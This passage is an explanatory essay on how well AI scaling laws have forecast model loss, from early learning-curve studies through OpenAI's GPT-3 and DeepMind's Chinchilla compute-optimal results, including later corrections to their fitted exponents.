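# How well AI scaling laws have forecast progress, and how far they justified large investments

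## What a scaling law predicts, and how to tell whether it held

In artificial intelligence, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, measure their error, fit a curve to the results and extend it to predict the error of a much larger model. AI developers have relied on such curves since about 2020 because large models cost too much to build by trial and error. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Whether this reliance was justified depends on how well the curves fitted later models and on what exactly they forecast.

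### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths make up nearly all of the model's parameters, and large models have many billions of them. The parameters start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. This process, repeated over billions or trillions of tokens, is called pretraining. For a leading model, it takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further to make it useful, but the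 classic scaling laws cover only pretraining.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.3 when p is 0.1, and the loss is the average over all the tokens. A loss of 2.7 means that the model is about as unsure, on average, as someone guessing among 15 equally likely tokens, while a loss of 2.055 corresponds to about 8. Loss can't reach zero because text is partly unpredictable; for example, no amount of training will let a model know for certain which name a novelist will pick for a minor character.

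Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used in training. For an ordinary model, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the safety report covered in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 800,000 times the compute for the billion-parameter model.

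### The formula

In its simplest general form, a scaling law for compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C the compute. E is the loss floor, the part that no amount of scaling removes. The remaining term, A·C^(−α), is the excess loss, which scaling can reduce. A sets its overall size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. (Other versions put data or parameters in the place of C, or give each a term of its own.)

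A relation of this kind, in which each tenfold rise in one quantity multiplies another by the same factor, is a power law. Move E to the left-hand side and take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is a straight line with slope −α. Forecasters like it for that reason: one can extend a straight line with a ruler, and a departure from it is easy to see. The subtraction matters. If one plots total loss instead, the line bends and flattens as it nears the floor even when the law is holding perfectly, and a reader may take the bend for a failure.

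Scaling laws predict diminishing returns. According to Zhao and Ren (2026) in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, halving the excess loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/α), where α is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.15, that is about 100 times the compute, and the next halving takes another factor of 100. A forecast of the loss can therefore be accurate to three decimal places even if the extra compute is a poor investment.

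### A forecast, step by step

The team fixes a recipe: the architecture, the mix of training data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the rules for choosing its settings. They use it to train small pilot models of increasing size and measure the loss of each on the same unseen text. They then choose the values of E, A and α that make the formula best fit those measurements. To predict the loss of the planned large run, they enter its compute into the fitted formula. They then train the large model under the same recipe and compare its measured loss with the prediction. The extrapolation factor is the large run's compute divided by that of the largest pilot.

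In an invented example, the fitted scaling law has a loss floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15. The largest pilot run had a loss of 2.7, which is 1.0 above the floor. The planned run is 1,000 times larger, so its loss should be 1,000^(−0.15), or 0.355, above the floor, for a total of 2.055.

If the true exponent is 0.14, the excess is 0.380 and the total is 2.080. The total then differs from the forecast by about 1.2%, and the excess by about 7%. The percentages differ because the floor makes up more than four-fifths of the total, and a forecaster deserves no credit for predicting the part of the loss that could not change. Even a forecaster who expected no improvement from a thousandfold increase would be out by only 31% of the total. A small percentage error in total loss can therefore make a forecast look better than it is, so it matters whether the error is measured against the total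 or the excess.

The effect grows with the distance extrapolated. At an extrapolation factor of 10, the same error in the exponent changes the excess by 2.3% rather than 7%. The floor is a bigger problem because nobody observes it directly, and a wrong floor also skews the fitted exponent. The three curves below all pass through 2.7 at the largest pilot with the same slope there, and they stay within about 0.02 of one another from a tenth of that scale to ten times it. With noisy runs, a team could easily choose any of them.

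| Fitted floor | Fitted exponent | Loss at 10× | Loss at 1,000× | Loss at 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 2.400 | 2.006 | 1.713 |
| 1.7 | 0.150 | 2.408 | 2.055 | 1.826 |
| 1.8 | 0.167 | 2.413 | 2.085 | 1.890 |

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same problem with real models. They fitted several independent curves, each to 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it because their estimates of the floor varied widely. A carefully fitted law still held for a model of 268 million parameters, which took 64 times the compute of the largest models in the fit. At much larger scales, a comparison between two designs can depend mainly on the estimated floors. When the team compared two placements of the transformer's normalisation layers (which keep the numbers inside the network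 in a workable range), one placement eventually overtook the other if each had its own floor, but stayed behind if they shared one.

The reliability of a forecast depends on how thoroughly the pilot runs are tuned. Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size. With 4 combinations they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the line appeared but extrapolated weakly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are far more sensitive to their settings than large ones. The choice of formula also matters. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute runs and tested them on 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the error of the commonly used formula.

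A scaling law holds only if training keeps working as models grow, a condition the formula leaves out. The training objective must keep rewarding better prediction, with no shortcut to a low loss. The data must contain patterns that are regular enough to learn and rich enough to keep learning from. The architecture must be able to express those patterns and stay numerically stable as it grows, the optimiser must keep making progress, and the hardware and software must run reliably for months. A bug that leaks a little information about the next token into the input can be harmless in a small model and ruin a large one. When a large run does worse than predicted, it may therefore be hard to tell whether the scaling law was wrong or the run had an engineering fault.

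### Three claims that share a word

People who say that "scaling works" may mean that loss, which is what the formula predicts, falls as predicted. They may instead mean that scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, rise as predicted, or that a model of a certain size gains the predicted ability to do a certain kind of work, which is what customers pay for.

The meaning of "scaling" has also changed. In the years after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it meant more parameters, then more compute, then more and better data. It now also includes reinforcement learning (training by reward on tasks) and longer reasoning at the time of use. The well-established scaling laws describe only how loss on one kind of text falls as the model and the supply of that text grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly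 from later training stages and from compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. An executive's claim that scaling continues may therefore be true without being about L(C).

The evidence on whether scaling laws predict benchmark scores is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell. Some of this comes from how the tasks are scored. If an answer needs ten tokens in a row to be right, and the chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%, so gradual improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream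 Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of held-out models to within 3 percentage points on average. But it extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7, and its fit left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing, where a sudden jump would begin. It seems that benchmark forecasts can work when the extrapolation is short and scores on the task have already risen above chance.

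In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two versions of the hypothesis by whether any result could refute them. The weak version holds that loss falls as a power law of compute. It is falsifiable, since the loss might stop falling, but they call it uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. The strong version holds that new abilities emerge suddenly and unpredictably as loss falls. They judge it unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so any result would be consistent with it. They recommend that researchers register their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

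The complaint about the strong version seems right about how people talk about abilities, but it doesn't apply to every forecast of them. "A model trained with this much compute will pass this test" can be proved wrong as clearly as any predicted loss curve. The critics are, if anything, too generous to the weak version, which is about loss. A team can refit a power law after every new run, and if a large model's loss lands above the line, the team can blame the tuning. That may even be the correct explanation, given how much tuning matters in small models. The claim about loss can clearly fail only if someone fixes the training recipe and writes down a predicted number before the run.

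### Four questions for any forecast

1. What quantity did the forecaster predict? Total loss is the easiest target, excess loss a more demanding one, and a benchmark score or a working ability harder again.
2. Over what extrapolation factor? A hit at 5 times the pilot compute and a hit at 5,000 times are very different achievements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, would judge a scaling law by its predictions at the scale where people will actually make decisions.
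3. Was the forecast on record beforehand? A curve that its authors publish together with the result may be an honest prediction, but a reader has no means of telling it from the best of several attempts.
4. Could outsiders check it? That takes the pilot losses, the fitting method and the final loss, and ideally a model that other people can run.

### Early measurements

The method is older than modern language models. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) at AT&T Bell Laboratories wanted to know whether a new network for reading handwritten digits was worth three weeks of training. *Learning Curves* modelled the error as a floor plus a power law in the number of training examples. It laid down the procedure that forecasters still follow, which is to measure at moderate sizes, plot the results on logarithmic axes, fit straight lines and extrapolate. From runs on up to 12,000 images, the group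 predicted that at 60,000 the new network would make less than half the errors of the old one. They then did the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction. By the four questions, this is a modest success. Users care about the quantity it forecast, and the digits came from a government database. But the forecast extrapolated over only a fivefold increase in data, and the paper reported the forecast and the outcome together.

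The first broad measurement came from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of processor time on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions that doubled in size over two to three orders of magnitude, searched for the best model at each size, and plotted its error against the amount of data. In every field they found a region where error followed a power law. They described it as the middle of three regions, between a small-data region where models do little better than guess and a floor that none of their real applications had yet reached. The power-law exponents describe how error changes with data, though Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite them as if they described compute.

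Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents were much closer to zero. The last column below is calculated from the exponents, ignoring any floor.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
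| Translation | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Language, by character | loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language, by word | loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

Better architectures and optimisers moved a curve down but didn't change its slope. Two quite different networks for word prediction had almost the same exponent. If that held generally, better methods would give a one-off gain, while the task would determine how quickly more data improved results. That would be a very strong argument for collecting more data and building bigger machines. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used the curves to estimate how much data a desired accuracy would require, and the estimates were largest for language.

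These results are weaker tests than they look. When the largest language models drifted off the line, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu searched harder for good settings, which closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the line partly guided the measurements meant to support it. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, criticized studies of this kind for seldom running statistical tests or trying other formulas, and considered the power law a good candidate at most. The Baidu group also did not predict the loss of a model far larger than any of theirs and then train it to check the prediction.

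## GPT-3: the first large bet on a fitted curve

The Baidu group drew its curves but never trained a much larger model to test them. OpenAI, an AI developer, tested its own curves this way in 2020. Its researchers published scaling laws for language models in January, and in May they reported on GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit those laws. GPT-3's loss was close to what the curve predicted. It is less clear how much the curve influenced the decision to build the model.

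### The curves of January 2020

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network that nearly all large language models use. The networks ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because counting those blurred the trend. They were trained on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. For a given number of parameters, the network's shape hardly affected its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

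The group fitted a separate power law for each of three quantities when the other two did not limit the model's performance. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Range in the experiments | Loss reduction from 10 times more | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 16% | 9,100 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | 20% | 1,500 times |
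| Compute | 0.050 | about eight orders of magnitude | 11% | 1 million times |

For compute, the formula is

L(C) = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050

with C in FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is the 11% cut. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million. These are changes in total loss, because the formulas have no floor term. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss must level off somewhere, but they saw no sign of it in their data and so had nothing to fit a floor to.

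Compute needs the largest increase of any row because it grows with model size, the number of tokens processed per update and the number of updates. By the group's other fits, halving the loss takes a model eight or nine thousand times larger, about 27 times as many tokens per update and 2.5 times as many updates. Multiplying these factors gives roughly 600,000 times the compute, fairly close to the factor of a million from the direct fit.

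The claim in the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that some trends span "more than seven orders of magnitude" is true of compute, but parameters covered about six and data between two and three. Much of the range also consists of models too small to be useful. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of the compute fit because going from one layer to two caused a visible bump in the curve. A long straight trend still gives good reason to expect the line to continue. But they had no theory of why the laws held, and they admitted that without one it was hard to say when to trust them.

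### Why a shallow curve was exciting

An 11% gain for ten times the compute sounds small. "Have these guys never heard of the law of diminishing returns?" the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht asked about OpenAI in Kahn (2020), *Inside big tech’s quest for human-level A.I*, published that same month. OpenAI's researchers had just measured how fast the returns diminished.

The percentage understates the gain, though, because loss is a logarithm and small differences compound over a passage. GPT-3 took about 270 times the compute of the largest run in the January study. On the fitted curve, that increase lowers the loss from about 2.33 to 1.76. For a single token, this is equivalent to guessing among six equally likely options instead of ten. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the real text a probability several trillion trillion times higher.

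The effect of the same step also depends on the unknown floor. If the floor were, say, 1.5, the step would remove about two-thirds of the excess loss. Kaplan and colleagues similarly argued that even a small drop in loss close to a floor might mean a large gain in quality. They also warned that a smooth curve could conceal abrupt changes in what models can do, much as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it. This gave reason to hope for such changes but did not predict them.

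The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing tenfold a year, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), and at that rate it would grow a millionfold in six years. But a single tenfold increase was still cheap by the standards of large companies. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a 2020 forum post, cited an estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's compute and guessed that labour cost another $10 million. Because the shape of the network hardly mattered, a team could also spend its money on size without first searching for a better design.

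### How close GPT-3 came

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of increasing size on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. On the standard schedule of the January study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have taken about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which gives the extrapolation factor of roughly 270. If OpenAI trained the smaller models first, the last step was only about a 13-fold increase in compute, from the 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-3.

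Brown and colleagues reported that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude with only a slight departure, "if any". Kaplan and colleagues had published two compute curves. The first came directly from their runs, which all processed the same number of tokens per update. That wasted compute on the small models and made the curve too steep. The second corrected for the waste, and they recommended it for predictions. At GPT-3's compute, the uncorrected curve gives a loss of about 1.61 and the corrected one about 1.76.

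The curve that OpenAI later fitted to the GPT-3 models gives a loss of about 1.73. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) list its exponent as 0.048 in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, compared with 0.050 in January. So the recommended curve missed by about 2%, and the one they had warned against missed by about 7%.

Changes in training may explain even the 2% discrepancy. GPT-3 was trained on a broader mix of text than the models used to fit the curve, including filtered web crawls, books and Wikipedia, and on passages twice as long. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences could shift the loss by up to about 2%, as much as the whole discrepancy. As a share of the excess loss, though, the discrepancy could be several times larger.

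This was a far stronger test of a scaling law than any before it, because the formula and its coefficients were public four months before the GPT-3 paper and the extrapolation was long. It was not fully a registered forecast, because nobody published a predicted loss for this particular model, and the publication dates don't show whether training had already begun when the formula appeared. Outsiders also couldn't check the measurement, since OpenAI did not release the model's parameters with the paper.

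### What nobody had put a number on

People remember GPT-3 for its ability to pick up a task from a few examples, rather than for its loss. A user could put worked examples into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and the model would often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task.

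OpenAI had hoped that GPT-3 would learn from its prompt. The company's previous model, GPT-2, had shown traces of this ability, though it answered only 4% of the questions correctly on a benchmark of real search queries. Loss improved smoothly with scale, and lower loss tended to go with better results on many tasks, so Brown and colleagues thought it "plausible" that learning from the prompt would improve strongly as well. They trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis, but didn't predict how large the improvement would be.

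On the benchmark where GPT-2 had scored 4%, GPT-3 scored 29.9% after seeing examples. On a set of trivia questions it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which beat systems trained specially for the task. In another test, the model had to predict the last word of a passage. Presenting this task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%, so results from the smallest model alone would have suggested that the format was harmful.

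The failures were just as hard to foresee. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether two sentences use a word in the same sense, or whether one sentence implies another. Nothing in the loss curve distinguished these tasks from the trivia questions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) later focused on this contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities, and used GPT-3's sudden gains in arithmetic as one example. The curve could support a decision to spend money on lowering the loss, but the belief that lower loss would be worth having rested on a looser argument, though the bet happened to turn out very well.

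### Did the curve drive the decision?

The best-known account comes from Anthropic, an AI company that several of the people involved founded after leaving OpenAI in December 2020. Anthropic wrote in a 2023 essay that members of its future founding team developed scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". These people were in a position to know, but they were describing their own work three years later, after the bet had succeeded, in an essay that uses scaling laws as evidence for rapid AI progress. The phrase "in part" also implies that there were other reasons, which it doesn't identify.

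Older evidence supports the cautious version. In October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Henighan and colleagues wrote that the model was "partially motivated by neural scaling laws". Many of the same people wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation, but it shows that the account was not invented later. There is firmer evidence that the scaling laws shaped how OpenAI spent the money, whatever persuaded it to spend it. Brown and colleagues explained that, because of the January analysis, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their version with about 3 billion parameters took roughly as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model almost ten times smaller.

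OpenAI also appears to have believed in size before the curve was published. Kahn's article appeared on 20 January 2020, three days before the date on OpenAI's page for *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), and it already placed the company firmly among those who thought that size was what mattered. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the company's head, Sam Altman, told Microsoft's chief executive that making models larger "keeps letting us solve seemingly impossible tasks". He was appealing to past successes, which by then included bots that had beaten the champion team at the video game Dota 2.

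Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project and later co-founded Anthropic, had held the belief even longer. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* traces it to speech recognition work at Baidu, which he joined in 2014. Amodei recalled that the "very smooth trends" there made a big impression on him. The 2019 measurements therefore probably put numbers on a belief he already held.

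Other companies could have read much the same evidence, because the Baidu curves had been public since 2017 and Google researchers had invented the transformer. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang* argued that Google's two AI laboratories had built nothing comparable because they did not believe in scaling the way Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, did. This is an outsider's opinion, but it is consistent with the other evidence. None of these accounts quotes a 2019 document in which someone entered GPT-3's planned compute into the formula and asked for the budget, which would settle whether the formula drove the decision.

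According to a Big Technology profile, OpenAI committed a very large share of its compute to the project, giving Amodei 50% to 60% of it, but the cost was only tens of millions of dollars. That is more than the forum post's estimate but still a small fraction of what Microsoft had just invested. If the loss had levelled off halfway, OpenAI would have lost some months and an affordable sum, and would have learned where the curve ended. A fairly good forecast was enough to justify a risk of that size.

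### A collision the authors saw coming

Kaplan and colleagues also predicted that their own laws would fail. Their prediction assumes that a developer follows their advice on dividing up a compute budget. For every tenfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about five times larger but only about twice as much data. That advice later turned out to be wrong.

The data law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach on a given amount of text. Under this law, loss falls as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. The advice was to grow data in proportion to C^0.26, so this limit falls roughly as C^(−0.025), which the group rounded to C^(−0.03). Under the compute law, loss falls as C^(−0.050), about twice as steeply. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss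 than the data allows, so at least one of the trends has to break at or before that point.

The group put the crossing at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. They warned that each figure could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction, because a small change in either slope moves the crossing a long way. Calculating from their rounded coefficients puts it about ten times further out. Even so, they had published a rough estimate of where their forecast would stop working, which few forecasters do.

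GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at which the two laws were expected to cross, on the central estimate. For 300 billion tokens the data law gives a limit of about 1.64, and GPT-3's loss was just above it at about 1.73, so the laws did not yet conflict. In January, Kaplan and colleagues had also conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the loss floor. GPT-3's loss came within a few hundredths of that figure without clearly levelling off. In October, Henighan and colleagues still could not get a meaningful estimate of the floor for language, even with data from the largest models. GPT-3 was trained on different text from the January models, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against the conjecture.

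Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict in models of low-resolution images, and wrote that they were not certain how it would resolve. They suspected that small models trained less efficiently than large ones, which would make the compute curve look steeper than it could stay. If so, they added, the best balance between model size and data might eventually have to change.

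## Chinchilla: the curve held but the spending advice was wrong

The balance changed in March 2022, when *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that developers had been building models far too large for the compute they had and training them on too little text. The researchers, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, trained a smaller model called Chinchilla on much more text. It beat a model four times its size that had used about the same compute. Loss had kept falling with compute roughly as Kaplan and colleagues forecast, so developers could not tell from the curve that they were wasting compute.

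### Dividing a fixed budget

Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of the model must halve the number of training tokens. The best size is between a model so large that training stops before it has learned much and one too small to keep improving with more text. As the budget C grows, the best number of parameters grows as C^a and the best number of tokens as C^(1−a), and the dispute is over the value of a.

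Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that the optimal number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50, so ten times the compute is best spent on 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times larger and only 6.5 times the text, while 0.50 implies about 32 times as much of each. With an exponent of 0.50, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, and it was about 20 in DeepMind's runs.

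The large models of the time were far from that ratio. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, DeepMind's own Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and each was trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. DeepMind estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 was.

### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways.

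In the envelope method, the group trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, it noted which model had the lowest loss. It then fitted a power law relating the sizes of those models to compute, and the exponent was 0.50.

For the fixed-budget method, the group set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. The losses for each budget formed a valley when plotted against model size. The group fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. Across the budgets, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.49.

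The formula method fitted one equation to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss floor, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To find the best split, one replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the N at which the loss stops falling. There

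α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

so a model 1% larger and a text 1% longer would help equally. It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which gives an exponent of 0.46.

The three methods share many of the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. The fixed-budget method also gave 0.50 on a second collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, which suggests the result did not depend on one dataset.

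### Chinchilla against Gopher

For the test, DeepMind used Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, about 190 times the largest budget in the fixed-budget runs. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens.

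| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (real search queries, five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the MMLU subjects and four of the BIG-bench tasks. It also had lower loss on every part of a large collection of test text, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave this less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to use, because it was smaller and needed less compute for each token.

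Chinchilla's MMLU score was also higher than forecasters had expected. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best score that any model would reach. Their average predictions were 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure 15 months early, using the same amount of training compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher.

The comparison was a mixed test of a scaling law. The extrapolation was long and the benchmarks measured things people care about. But DeepMind predicted that the smaller model would win without publishing a figure for how much, and the prediction appeared together with the result. DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser and slightly changed the data mix and tokeniser, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new split between model size and training data. A smaller experiment at 10^21 FLOP was better controlled.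 DeepMind trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the size based on its own analysis, and one of 4.74 billion, the size based on Kaplan and colleagues' analysis. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the first advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the gap came from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so a run that stopped early missed the benefit of lowering the rate gradually, which made short training look worse than it was. Two studies in 2024 found that this plausible explanation accounted for little of the gap.

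In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) argued that Kaplan and colleagues got too high an exponent because they left the tables that turn tokens into numbers out of their parameter counts. These tables are a tiny share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters and most of it in smaller models. As small models grow, the parameter count that Kaplan and colleagues used therefore grows much faster than the total, which raises the exponent. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from the Chinchilla formula, counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had over the same range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

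That simulation assumes the Chinchilla formula is right, so it can show only that the two studies are compatible. Pearce and Song also trained real models, but the largest had under 5 million parameters. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it analyses over 900 training runs, with models of up to 901 million parameters. The researchers first imitated the 2020 set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, on two sets of web text.

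| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the settings for each size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(The first row is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues arrived at 0.73 by adjusting a raw estimate of 0.88.)

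The warm-up in the 2020 study lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. For many small models that was as long as the entire best training run, so they needed extra text to get past it. The study also fixed the amount of text processed per update at about half a million tokens, which left small models with only a few hundred updates. Both faults made small models seem to need more text than they did. Larger models then seemed to need little more text than small ones, so extra compute seemed best used to make models larger.

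Matching the learning-rate schedule moved the exponent by only 0.03, although DeepMind had suspected that the schedule caused the error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of DeepMind's explanation, attributing the error to measurements taken early in training.

Porian and colleagues found that shorter warm-ups and better tuning lowered the loss a lot in small models but only slightly in larger ones. Henighan and colleagues had suspected this in 2020. Such a fault is hard to spot because it can change a line's slope without visibly curving it.

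### The error in Chinchilla's own fit

DeepMind's paper contained a mistake too. Its published formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind trained the model on 20 tokens per parameter. The conflict was visible in the appendix, where the fixed-budget method gave 1.7 trillion tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model and the formula method gave 4.1 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the two methods differed because the formula method gave less weight to small runs and because the data curved slightly.

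Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a simpler cause. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 runs from a figure in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. Their refit gave

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

which implies an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and this made it stop before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed the fault.

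The early stop also explains why the paper's interval for the exponent was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own interval is about 50 times wider. Sun and Xiao later decoded the figure with an automatic tool and reproduced the correction (*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, 2026).

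The published formula gives a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla and the corrected one gives 1.97, a difference of under 3%, so checking only the predicted loss would not have revealed the published formula's errors. Its advice on data was wrong by a factor of about 3.5. Its estimate of the loss floor was also too low by 0.12, a large error given that the corrected formula puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above the floor.

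The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the formula first published with it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts listed for DeepMind's models differ from a standard calculation by up to 15.2%. Refitting with either set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately altered the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio change with scale, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model. Leaving the token tables out of the counts in 2020 had a similar effect.

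### What a bad split costs

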